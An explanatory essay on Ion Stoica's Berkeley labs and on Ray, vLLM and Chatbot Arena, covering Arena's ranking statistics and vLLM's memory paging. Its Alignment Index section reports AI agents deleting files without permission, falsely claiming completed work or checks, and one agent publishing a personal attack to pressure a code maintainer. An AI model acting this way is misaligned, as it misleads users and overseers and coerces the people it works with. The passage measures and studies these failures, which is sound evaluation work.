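# Ion Stoica's role in Chatbot Arena, vLLM and Ray

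## Who is Ion Stoica, and what does Stoica argue for?

Ion Stoica (born 1964 or 1965) is a Romanian-American computer scientist who works on distributed systems, the software that lets many computers work on one job. He has been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2000 and has co-founded four companies: the analytics firm Conviva in 2006, the data and AI software company Databricks in 2013, Anyscale in 2019 and Arena in 2025. His 2026 speaker biography for the RAISE Summit lists him as director of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and executive chairman of both Databricks and Anyscale. It also credits him with having "helped lead" the development of Ray, vLLM and Chatbot Arena. Students did much of the work of building them.

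All three projects involve language models. A language model is a program trained on text that answers a prompt by producing one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine which token comes next. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. (Stoica usually calls these "open-source models", although developers often publish the weights without the training data.) Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.

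Ray spreads computing work over many machines, vLLM serves models efficiently, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes rather than by scores on a fixed benchmark.

### The Berkeley labs

Berkeley's systems researchers work in labs that last five years. For each lab, a few professors from different fields agree on a direction, bring in their students and raise money. In Sequoia Capital's *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*, a podcast interview from about mid-2024, Stoica traces the custom back 40 or 50 years to David Patterson and Randy Katz, whose labs worked on simplified processors and arrays of cheap disks.

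AMPLab (for Algorithms, Machines and People) opened in 2011, with Stoica, Michael Franklin and Michael Jordan as co-directors, and grew to eleven faculty members and more than 40 students. RISELab followed in 2017, and VentureBeat's *Amazon, Google, Huawei, and Microsoft sponsor UC Berkeley RISELab, AMPLab's successor* lists eleven corporate backers. The Sky Computing Lab opened in 2022, according to the investor Lightspeed, which names Databricks, Anyscale, Opaque and Ponder among the companies that grew out of this line of labs. The AI Systems Lab should open in 2027 under Stoica. BusinessGhana's *Databricks, Perplexity co-founder pledges $100M on new fund for AI researchers* reports that the lab will get $3 million a year for five years from an institute that Andy Konwinski is funding. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, so wealth from an earlier Berkeley lab is probably helping to fund the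 new one.

Stoica recalls that defence research funding for the labs dried up around the time he arrived, and that the group then asked Google for $500,000 a year for four years, a sum unheard of at the time. AMPLab still had a National Science Foundation grant and a defence grant, but engineers from the corporate sponsors now came to the labs' retreats and described problems in their own systems. Stoica thinks this is where good research problems come from. If other people use your system, he argues, they will push it in directions you didn't plan, and you will be the first to see what needs solving next. Some academics object that this approach involves too much engineering for a university. Stoica answers that the alternative is to ask Google or Microsoft what their problems are, and that a company may have good reasons for leaving those problems unsolved.

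### Spark and Databricks

Apache Spark, a system for processing more data than one machine can hold, is the clearest case of a lab project becoming a company. Stoica told Sequoia Capital that some of Jordan's students wanted to enter a Netflix contest to build a better film recommender, and the systems researchers told them to use Hadoop, the standard open-source tool of the day. Hadoop was very slow because it wrote its results to disk between steps. A learning algorithm goes over the same data many times, so every pass required another round of reading and writing. Matei Zaharia, a doctoral student of Stoica and Scott Shenker, quickly built a system that kept the data in memory.

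Stoica had run into the same delay at Conviva, where analysts wanted quick answers to one-off questions. The group still didn't know whether real datasets would fit in memory, so they looked at records from Hadoop clusters at Yahoo, Microsoft and elsewhere. They found that people rarely queried all of their data. People mostly wanted data from the previous day or week, which often did fit in memory.

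Stoica, Zaharia and five others founded Databricks in 2013. Stoica was chief executive until January 2016, when Ali Ghodsi took over. The founders planned to make Spark the standard tool for data processing, then make Databricks the best place to run it. They considered other outcomes, including one in which Spark failed and their product succeeded anyway, but decided the company was most likely to succeed if Spark did. So they signed partnerships with Cloudera and Hortonworks, two Hadoop companies that could use Spark to compete with them. If a rival built a better Spark product, Stoica says, "we deserve to lose." Later, they had tens of engineers work for a year on a version for Microsoft's cloud, which was a big risk for a small company.

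Spark remained open source, and Databricks charged for a hosted service around it. The service began as a notebook in which data scientists could explore data without managing the machines. Early customers bought it to do machine learning, but a few months later the company found that very few were doing any. Their data was missing or messy, so they were using Spark to collect and clean it. Databricks then built more for that kind of work. It also released other tools as open source, such as Delta and MLflow. By June 2026, its revenue was running at $6.9 billion a year.

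That is good evidence that a company can give away its core software and still grow very large, but weaker evidence that openness caused the growth. Stoica attributes a fair amount of it to luck and timing, and points out that nobody can go back and try the alternatives.

### Who built Ray, vLLM and Chatbot Arena

Doctoral students led each of the later projects. Philipp Moritz and Robert Nishihara led Ray, and then founded Anyscale with Stoica. Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li led vLLM. Wei-Lin Chiang and Lianmin Zheng led the Chatbot Arena paper as members of LMSYS, a research group that also released the Vicuna chatbot. People at Berkeley and other universities started LMSYS in 2023. Stoica is listed last on the main research paper for each of the three projects, a position that usually goes to the senior supervisor in computer science.

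Chatbot Arena, vLLM and Ray all started at the university, and none began as a Databricks product, although Stoica chairs that company. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast from one of Arena's investors, Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe Chatbot Arena as a research side project that became a company, and name Chiang, Stoica and Anastasios Angelopoulos as its co-founders. When Sequoia Capital asked Stoica to pick one project or student from his lab, he picked both vLLM and Chatbot Arena.

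Stoica says he contributes largely by choosing which problems to work on. This is harder to see from outside than code would be. He tells his students that everyone who gets into Berkeley can solve problems, so their choice of problems sets them apart.

### The case for open models

Stoica expects companies to prefer open-weight models, "everything being equal", because these models give them more control over their data. A bank or a carmaker, for example, has data that its competitors don't. It wants to use that data without sending it to someone else, and to be able to check afterwards what data went into a decision. With an open-weight model, it can do both on machines it controls, and can train the model further on its own records. But while a firm is still finding out whether AI is useful to it, Stoica thinks it will often choose the most powerful closed model available. Cost and control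 start to matter once the firm wants to use AI at scale. Stoica also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since hosting and adapting them is part of Databricks' business.

The other half of Stoica's argument is about research. When he came to the United States, he admired how universities, government and industry worked together, most notably on the internet. He told Sequoia Capital that for AI this partnership "is broken" because companies work in silos, universities lack the computing power, and the government doesn't invest enough. He fears that academics will give up on new model designs and only make small changes to existing ones, and that the United States will lose in the long run. Consistent with this, the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, up from around 60% two years earlier.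 But it also reports that the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs.

By June 2025 Stoica had turned this into a comparison with China. The description of Redpoint's *Co-Founder of Databricks & LMArena on Current Eval Limitations* (2025), a podcast interview, gives his view that the United States is at a structural disadvantage in open-source AI. A newsletter essay on that interview, *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, reports his reasoning: the leading American labs are all doing more or less the same work, and because they do it in secret, none can build on another's results. Labs that publish their weights and tools don't have to repeat each other's work. (The essay adds a good deal of its own, about Chinese industrial data and the way Chinese universities promote people, which one shouldn't credit to Stoica.)

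A year later, Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) described Chinese models as mostly open, cheaper, and 90% as capable as an American model. The 90% figure looks approximate and must depend on which tasks one counts. But if it is close, the condition in Stoica's argument about companies now holds for a lot of ordinary work, largely because of Chinese labs.

### Released weights and the evidence for regulation

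The standard objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that serves a model from its own machines can fix a fault, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it has no say over the copies on other people's computers. Anyone with a copy then has the control that Stoica's corporate customers like so much, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

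In the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), Stoica and sixteen co-authors offer a way to approach the question, though not quite an answer. They recommend that researchers measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as a search engine. They want the results to inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. If a model adds almost no danger, it hardly matters that its release is permanent.

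Marginal risk is measured at one point in time, but published weights stay public permanently. Better tools and further training could make an old model more dangerous than it looked, though its marginal risk could also shrink as other models overtake it. Even so, a developer who wrongly withheld weights can publish them later, whereas a mistaken release can't be undone.

The statement dates from September 2024, during the fight over SB-1047, California's bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Bommasani and colleagues ask for more research on risks of every kind, from scams to biological weapons, and for more transparency from developers, which they think a registry of capable models might improve. They leave open how much developers should tell the public, trusted third parties or the government. They also want tests before release and incident reports after it to give early warning,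 better defences, and a less divided research community. They say no solid evidence supports the thresholds in the American and European rules of the time, which singled out models by the amount of computing used in training. Their most practical idea is a blueprint that pairs conditions with responses, so that people who disagree about whether AI will soon enable large cyberattacks could still agree now on what to do if it does.

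*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the sentence that says "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard." It quotes the sentence alongside a demand by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that governments leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks. The paper objects that such a high standard leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation before.

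The seventeen pair their high bar for evidence with a long list of ways to gather it, while Casado mostly asks governments to wait. By July 2025 the group had grown to twenty, still including Stoica, and its position had become more definite. It wanted governments to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith and to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The group also acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies to delay policy.

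### Reliability and specifications

Stoica also argues repeatedly that AI systems aren't dependable enough. He told Sequoia Capital that a demo needs one impressive case, while a product has to work in every case. Most applications of language models therefore have a person check the output, such as a draft or code, and he expects that person to become the bottleneck.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, blame much of this on the vagueness of what people ask for. They split the description of a task in two. A statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check the result. Some of their examples:

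| Task | Is the request clear? | Can the user check the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by substituting it into the equation |
| Name the longest river in the world | Yes | Not without already knowing |
| Say how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris | No, but the user can fix it | Not from the prompt alone |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No | No |

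Substitution confirms that 0, 1 and −1 all solve the equation, but ruling out others also requires knowing that a cubic has at most three solutions. The Venice question is unclear because there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas, and because the user hasn't said whether to drive or fly.

Engineers in older fields rely on specifications for nearly everything, and Stoica and colleagues want the same for what he calls compound AI systems, which are applications that combine several models and tools. If every part of a car has a specification, a mechanic can test each part alone to find and replace the faulty one, and another manufacturer can reuse the design. If the specifications are tight enough, the system can also run without supervision. The proposal is linked to Stoica's case for openness. Only a few companies can develop the best models, which cost hundreds of millions of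 dollars, but many more people could contribute parts to a modular system.

One simple remedy is a rule setting a minimum price, which would have caught the error when a Chevrolet customer service chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. For unclear prompts, the paper suggests having a model answer several times and comparing the results. If a user asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, some versions may also count "the", and the user can say which she meant once she is shown the difference. This won't catch everything, because a model could make the same wrong assumption every time.

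The paper sets out a position and a research programme but reports no experiment measuring the benefit of better specifications. Its best evidence is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model whose most impressive results came in problem-solving and reasoning, where clear specifications are easier to write. However, software engineers have had tools for fully precise specifications for years and use them mainly where failure is very expensive, as in chip design or reactor control, because the specifications are so hard to write.

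Some requests will never have one. Stoica and colleagues concede that the user who wants the poem may not know what a good poem looks like until they see it. Somebody has to read the answers and choose between them, and on Chatbot Arena the public does this.

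## How does Chatbot Arena turn votes into a ranking?

In March 2023 LMSYS released Vicuna, a chatbot that it had no good way to grade. The group had started from LLaMA, Meta's language model, which could continue a text but was poor at conversation. LMSYS trained it further on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a site called ShareGPT. Vicuna was much better at conversation than LLaMA, but the benchmarks of the day, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer questions, barely showed the difference.

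In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, for example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA and Vicuna a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both got it right, so a benchmark that stopped there would give them the same mark. When asked for three examples of how the purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

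As a stopgap, LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, grade the answers. The title of the announcement described Vicuna as "impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT quality". The figure needed its asterisk because nobody had systematically checked whether GPT-4's grades matched people's. Vicuna had also learned from ChatGPT's answers, so GPT-4, which came from the same company as ChatGPT, might have favoured Vicuna's style regardless of quality.

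### Checking GPT-4 against people

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues tried to check more rigorously whether GPT-4's judgments matched people's. The researchers wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs too. The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, which had just opened.

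| Who agrees with whom | Ties left out | Ties counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-bench (first question) | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, MT-bench (first question) | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

The paper's headline figure, over 80% agreement, excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With or without these cases, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But agreement ranged from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so GPT-4 was least reliable on the close comparisons that matter most at the top of a ranking.

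Zheng and colleagues also found several biases. To test for position bias, they generated two very similar answers to each question and showed them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 24%. When the verdicts differed, it was usually because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. The remedy is to declare a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders.

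To test for a bias towards length, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 was worse at judging maths, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Sometimes the answer it was shown misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it its own solution for reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

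The paper did not have enough data to establish whether models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. Three years later, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses.

A model can improve on a preference test by learning to answer in a way the judge prefers, without learning much else. Zheng and colleagues trained the smallest LLaMA on just 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MT-bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, almost exactly what it reached with the full set of conversations. Its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

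### One battle

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, with no suggestions from the site, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both to see which is better, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If a model reveals its identity during the conversation, for example by mentioning OpenAI, a keyword filter removes the conversation.

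*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why users are asked to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Thousands of strangers will never share a marking scheme, but each can say which answer they prefer. Users also bring new prompts every day, so developers can't train on the questions in advance, as they can when a fixed benchmark's questions have leaked.

### From votes to scores

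The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these votes into a ranking. It gives each model a single number, R, here the Arena score, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. Then 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the battles that don't end in a tie. Some other leads:

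| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive battles won |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model with a 100-point lead over another therefore still loses to it more than a third of the time. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess ratings that set the size of a point. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 to every score would change nothing.

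The formula also lets the site compare models that voters have never seen side by side. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only to the extent that one number can describe a model, but a model may be strong at code and weak at poetry. An Arena score is therefore an average of how a model does on whatever people happened to ask.

The site originally used Elo ratings, the chess system, which update after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. With a step size of 32, a win between equals moves each side by 16 points. Elo counts recent games more, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. But a model with fixed weights doesn't change between battles, so a vote from last month is as informative as one from today. Elo would also produce different ratings if the same votes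 came in a different order.

The Bradley–Terry method uses all the votes together to find the scores that would have made them most probable. Chiang and colleagues say only that the new scores are "better for the purpose of statistical estimation", but the order problem is probably a large part of the reason for the change. They also weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair of models, so that the pairs shown most often don't dominate the result.

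### Uncertainty and the choice of pairs

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value. Chiang and colleagues calculate the interval using "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula isn't exactly right. They rank each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

For example, if three models have scores of 1,300 ± 10, 1,292 ± 10 and 1,270 ± 5, the top two intervals overlap, so both models rank first. The third model's interval ends at 1,275, below both of the others, so it ranks third. This rule makes it unlikely that a model ranks too low, but a model with few votes and a wide interval can rank too high.

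To get narrow intervals from fewer votes, the site favours pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. These are typically pairs with few votes or unpredictable results. Chiang and colleagues tested their method on simulated votes based on 213,576 real ones. To estimate how often each model beats each other model, it needed 4,400 votes, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was small for estimating the models' scores, which took 16,400 votes with their method and 17,200 with random pairing.

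The Chatbot Arena team also tried to detect people who vote carelessly or in bad faith by comparing each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. They tested this on 25 normal users and 25 they had picked out by hand as abnormal, such as users who typed "hi" a hundred times. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the abnormal users and missed the other 12. It wrongly flagged one normal user.

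### What the 2024 paper found about the votes

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions. The largest cluster held only about 1% of prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts were varied, but not that they match what people use language models for elsewhere. Chiang's team expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that how people use a chat site may not resemble how they use models inside a company.

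Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students didn't know which model was which, and spent three to five minutes on each battle checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors.

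Those errors didn't cancel out. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, a small open-weight model, in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. On Arena's scale, the difference between 81% and 89% is more than 100 points. Voters ranked the models in the right order but understated the gap between them. The test also paired unevenly matched models, on which judges tend to agree, so it is weaker evidence of how well voters rank two leading models 10 points apart. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

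### Open-weight models in the same ranking

Chatbot Arena put open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral into the same anonymous battles as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Voters who didn't know which model wrote an answer couldn't favour it for coming from a famous company. A small developer with no evaluation budget could get thousands of human judgements (an average of 8,000 votes per model). Anyone choosing a model could see what they would give up by picking an open-weight one.

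In early 2024, how well open-weight models compared with closed ones depended heavily on the task. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B, one of the larger open-weight models, on prompts from several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations and 58% on travel plans. On a harder benchmark they built from users' prompts, the gap between the closed models and the best open-weight ones was wider than on MT-bench. The shared ranking helped open-weight models get noticed, and testing them on users' prompts also showed where they fell short.

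### Agent Arena

A vote between two answers works less well for agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps using tools such as web search or a command line. A session can run to hundreds of turns, and few people would repeat one to compare two models. In June 2026 Arena, the company that now runs the site, launched Agent Mode and a ranking based on it, Agent Arena. The user works with one agent, which runs on a model the site picks at random. In one week Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

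The original ranking combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent's fix satisfied the user after a correction
- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error it had made on the command line
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Arena calls the method causal tracing. For now, Arena varies only the main model and assigns it at random, so the method amounts to a randomized trial with many arms. No model gets systematically easier jobs, so a difference in results should come from the model. For each signal, Arena takes a model's average result and subtracts the average over all models, with each model counted equally. It then averages these effects across the signals and gives recent sessions more weight.

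If users confirm success in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks with three models, the average is 60%, so the models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a fourth model with 80% raises the average to 65% and lowers the first model's effect from +10 to +5, although that model works as well as before. In the June ranking, Arena put Grok 4.3 at −25.1%.

On 18 November 2026 the company updated the method, which now gives equal weight to four signals: Task Completion, Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability (Arena, 2026). Invented tools no longer count towards the score. The help page defines Bash Reliability both as whether the agent caused a failed command and as how quickly it recovers, so it's unclear what that quarter of the score measures.

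Random assignment also can't correct some problems that arise after a session starts. If people given a bad agent leave without clicking anything, Task Completion doesn't count their failures. When a response looks likely to break a session, the system may switch to another model partway through.

Arena still ranks open-weight models alongside closed ones. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, ranks 69 entries using about 1.06 million sessions. Some models are entered several times at different effort settings. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points, at a median cost of $33.11 a task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 24th.

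### The Alignment Index

A user who marks a task as done may not have noticed that the agent skipped part of it. Arena's June post already described agents that hid unfinished work and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". On 8 October 2026 the company launched the Alignment Index to measure failures of this kind. (Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system does what people actually want it to do.) The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions, and counts three types of failure:

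- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Arena still found agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that they never ran.

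These are real failures on real work, and random assignment makes it reasonable to compare models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also looked at real sessions and found severe overselling, which gives a false impression of success, in 1.8% of them. But each model there had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the results don't show which model is more honest. The 1.8% also counts only severe cases, and a looser definition would give a higher figure, so comparing rates between studies requires care.

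A model can score better on the index without having better intentions, though. An agent that finishes the job has nothing to cover up, so deceptive completion should become rarer as models become more capable, even if they are just as willing to mislead when they fail. Measuring how often each model admits failure on the tasks it failed would help separate capability from willingness to mislead. The index also includes only deception that a person or program detects, so an agent that misled both the user and the grader would get a good score.

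Rare failures are also easy to miss. Spread evenly, 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would then not appear at all for roughly 70% of the models that have it. Anthropic (2026) describes a worrying example in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into changing the decision. Anthropic tests for such behaviour under controlled conditions. These tests can expose problems that ordinary use almost never triggers, but they can't measure how common those problems are.

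There is some reason to think that three types of failure help predict others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming, and found a general factor that explained much of the variation between them. A model that does well on one behaviour therefore tends to do well on others. Relying on this for the most serious failures would be risky, since a correlation across mostly ordinary behaviours might not hold for them.

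The Alignment Index also isn't designed to test what happens when the user has bad intentions, so Arena released a preview of a separate agent safety ranking on 3 December 2026. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, out of 180,000 real conversations. Arena ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models grade the results.

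On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Over five attempts, MiniMax's model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would be about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently and comply with others repeatedly. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in text. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models, so the results can't show whether open-weight models are more willing than closed ones to help with an attack.

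## How does vLLM make models cheaper to run, and what does Ray add?

When Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, LMSYS had to serve popular open-weight models to the public on a limited number of university GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. According to the vLLM team's announcement that June, switching to vLLM let LMSYS handle the same traffic with half as many GPUs. vLLM does this mainly by fitting more requests into each GPU's memory at once.

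### The KV cache

To produce a token, a language model looks back over all the tokens before it. In each layer of the model, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query, q, with the key k of each token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / (sum of exp(q·k_t / √d) over all tokens t so far)

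Here d is the length of the lists. The layer then averages the values using these weights, so the tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the answer grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

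The cache takes up a lot of room. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, work out the size for OPT-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It has 40 layers, and each key or value consists of 5,120 numbers of two bytes each:

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or about 0.8 MB per token

OPT can handle 2,048 tokens, including the prompt, so a single request can use more than 1.6 GB of memory. On a 40 GB GPU, the weights take 26 GB and about 12 GB is left for the cache.

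That 12 GB limits how many requests the GPU can work on together, which largely determines the cost of each. The GPU has to read the weights from memory at every step, whether it is producing one token for one user or thirty tokens for thirty users. Batching, or handling many requests together, spreads that cost. (A firm that sends its model one request at a time gains little from this, however good the software is.)

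Earlier serving systems stored each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. They couldn't know how long an answer would be, so they typically reserved room for the longest one possible. In 12 GB, that allows 7 requests of 2,048 tokens. If the requests really use 500 tokens each, storing only what they use would fit about 29. (Kwon and colleagues seem to count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, which would make it 31.)

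In their tests of such systems, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens. The rest was either reserved for tokens that hadn't been generated yet or never would be, or lost in gaps between reservations. Knowing the exact length of each answer in advance wouldn't fix this, because each request would still hold all its memory from the start.

### PagedAttention

Operating systems have handled a similar problem since the 1960s by dividing memory into small pages of equal size. PagedAttention, the method Kwon and colleagues developed, likewise divides the KV cache into blocks that each hold the keys and values of 16 tokens by default. A request's blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a block table records where each one is.

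The paper's example uses blocks of four tokens and a prompt of seven:

1. vLLM takes two free blocks, numbers 7 and 1, and enters them in the block table. Block 7 holds the first four tokens and block 1 the other three.
2. The first token of the answer fills the empty slot in block 1.
3. The next token needs a new block, so vLLM takes block 3 and adds it to the table.
4. When the answer ends, all three blocks become available to other requests.

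A request can waste only the unfilled part of its last block. With 16-token blocks, it wastes at most 15 slots, or about 12 MB for OPT-13B, whereas a 500-token request with a full reservation wastes more than 1.2 GB. Smaller blocks would waste even less, but GPUs read them less efficiently.

Blocks also let answers share memory. If a programmer asks for several versions of a function, every version starts from the same prompt, so vLLM stores the prompt once and counts how many answers use each block. Before changing a block that another answer still uses, vLLM copies the block and changes the copy. This technique, called copy-on-write, also comes from operating systems. For several independent answers to one prompt, sharing saved 6% to 10% of cache memory on short instructions and 16% to 31% on longer conversations. It saved 38% to 66% in beam search, which keeps several overlapping candidate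 answers and drops the least likely ones as it goes.

Because vLLM doesn't reserve memory in advance, it can run out partway through an answer. It then pauses the newest requests and either moves their blocks to the machine's ordinary memory or deletes the blocks and recomputes them later. Recomputing them is faster than the original computation because the model can process all the known tokens at once.

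### The 2023 tests

Part of vLLM's speed comes from continuous batching, which an earlier system called Orca introduced. After every token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join it, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. Continuous batching makes better use of the GPU's time, so it works well with PagedAttention, which makes better use of the GPU's memory.

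Kwon and colleagues sent each system requests at random times, using the lengths of real prompts and answers, and measured how many requests per second it could handle before delays rose sharply. Orca wasn't publicly available, so they wrote their own version of it. One variant reserved space for the maximum length of every answer. Another was given the length of each answer in advance, information a real system couldn't have.

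| Test | Compared with | vLLM's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT conversations | Orca, knowing answer lengths | 1.7 to 2.7 times |
| ShareGPT conversations | Orca, reserving the maximum | 2.7 to 8 times |
| ShareGPT conversations | FasterTransformer, from Nvidia | up to 22 times |
| Chatbot with long histories | All variants of Orca | 2 times |
| Translation with a shared five-example prompt | Orca, knowing answer lengths | 3.58 times |

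The paper's summary figure is a gain of 2 to 4 times. The best measure of what paging adds is probably the comparison on ShareGPT conversations with the version of Orca that was given the answer lengths in advance, since it also used continuous batching. FasterTransformer didn't, so a good part of the 22-fold gain over it comes from continuous batching, which was Orca's idea. vLLM's advantage was smaller when OPT-175B, a much larger model, answered short prompts with 264 GB free for the cache, because memory was plentiful and the GPUs' computing speed became the limit.

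Other serving systems have since adopted paging, so the table is no longer a useful guide for choosing between them. Models have also changed. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, shares keys and values between parts of each layer and needs only about 0.13 MB of memory per token. But it accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and a request of that length fills about 17 GB, so memory is still scarce.

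### What paging costs

Standard attention code requires keys and values to be side by side in memory. PagedAttention needs rewritten code that looks up each block first, and the lookups take time. Kwon and colleagues found that the attention step was 20% to 26% slower than FasterTransformer's, but the rest of the model was unaffected and the larger batches more than made up for the slowdown.

*vAttention* (2024) proposes a way to avoid this overhead. It gives each request a long unbroken run of memory addresses, but assigns physical memory to them only as the answer grows. Attention code written for unbroken memory works without changes. vAttention generated tokens up to 1.99 times as fast as vLLM's own code when it was built into vLLM and combined with FlashAttention-2, a fast and widely used attention program.

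That figure combines the effect of paging with other reasons vLLM's attention code was slower. *vAttention*'s overall throughput on long texts was up to 1.18 times that of the paged version of FlashAttention-2. I think this is the better estimate of the slowdown from paging itself by then, and it is modest. The objection about extra work has held up better, since FlashAttention-3 came out without support for paging and *vAttention* could use it straight away.

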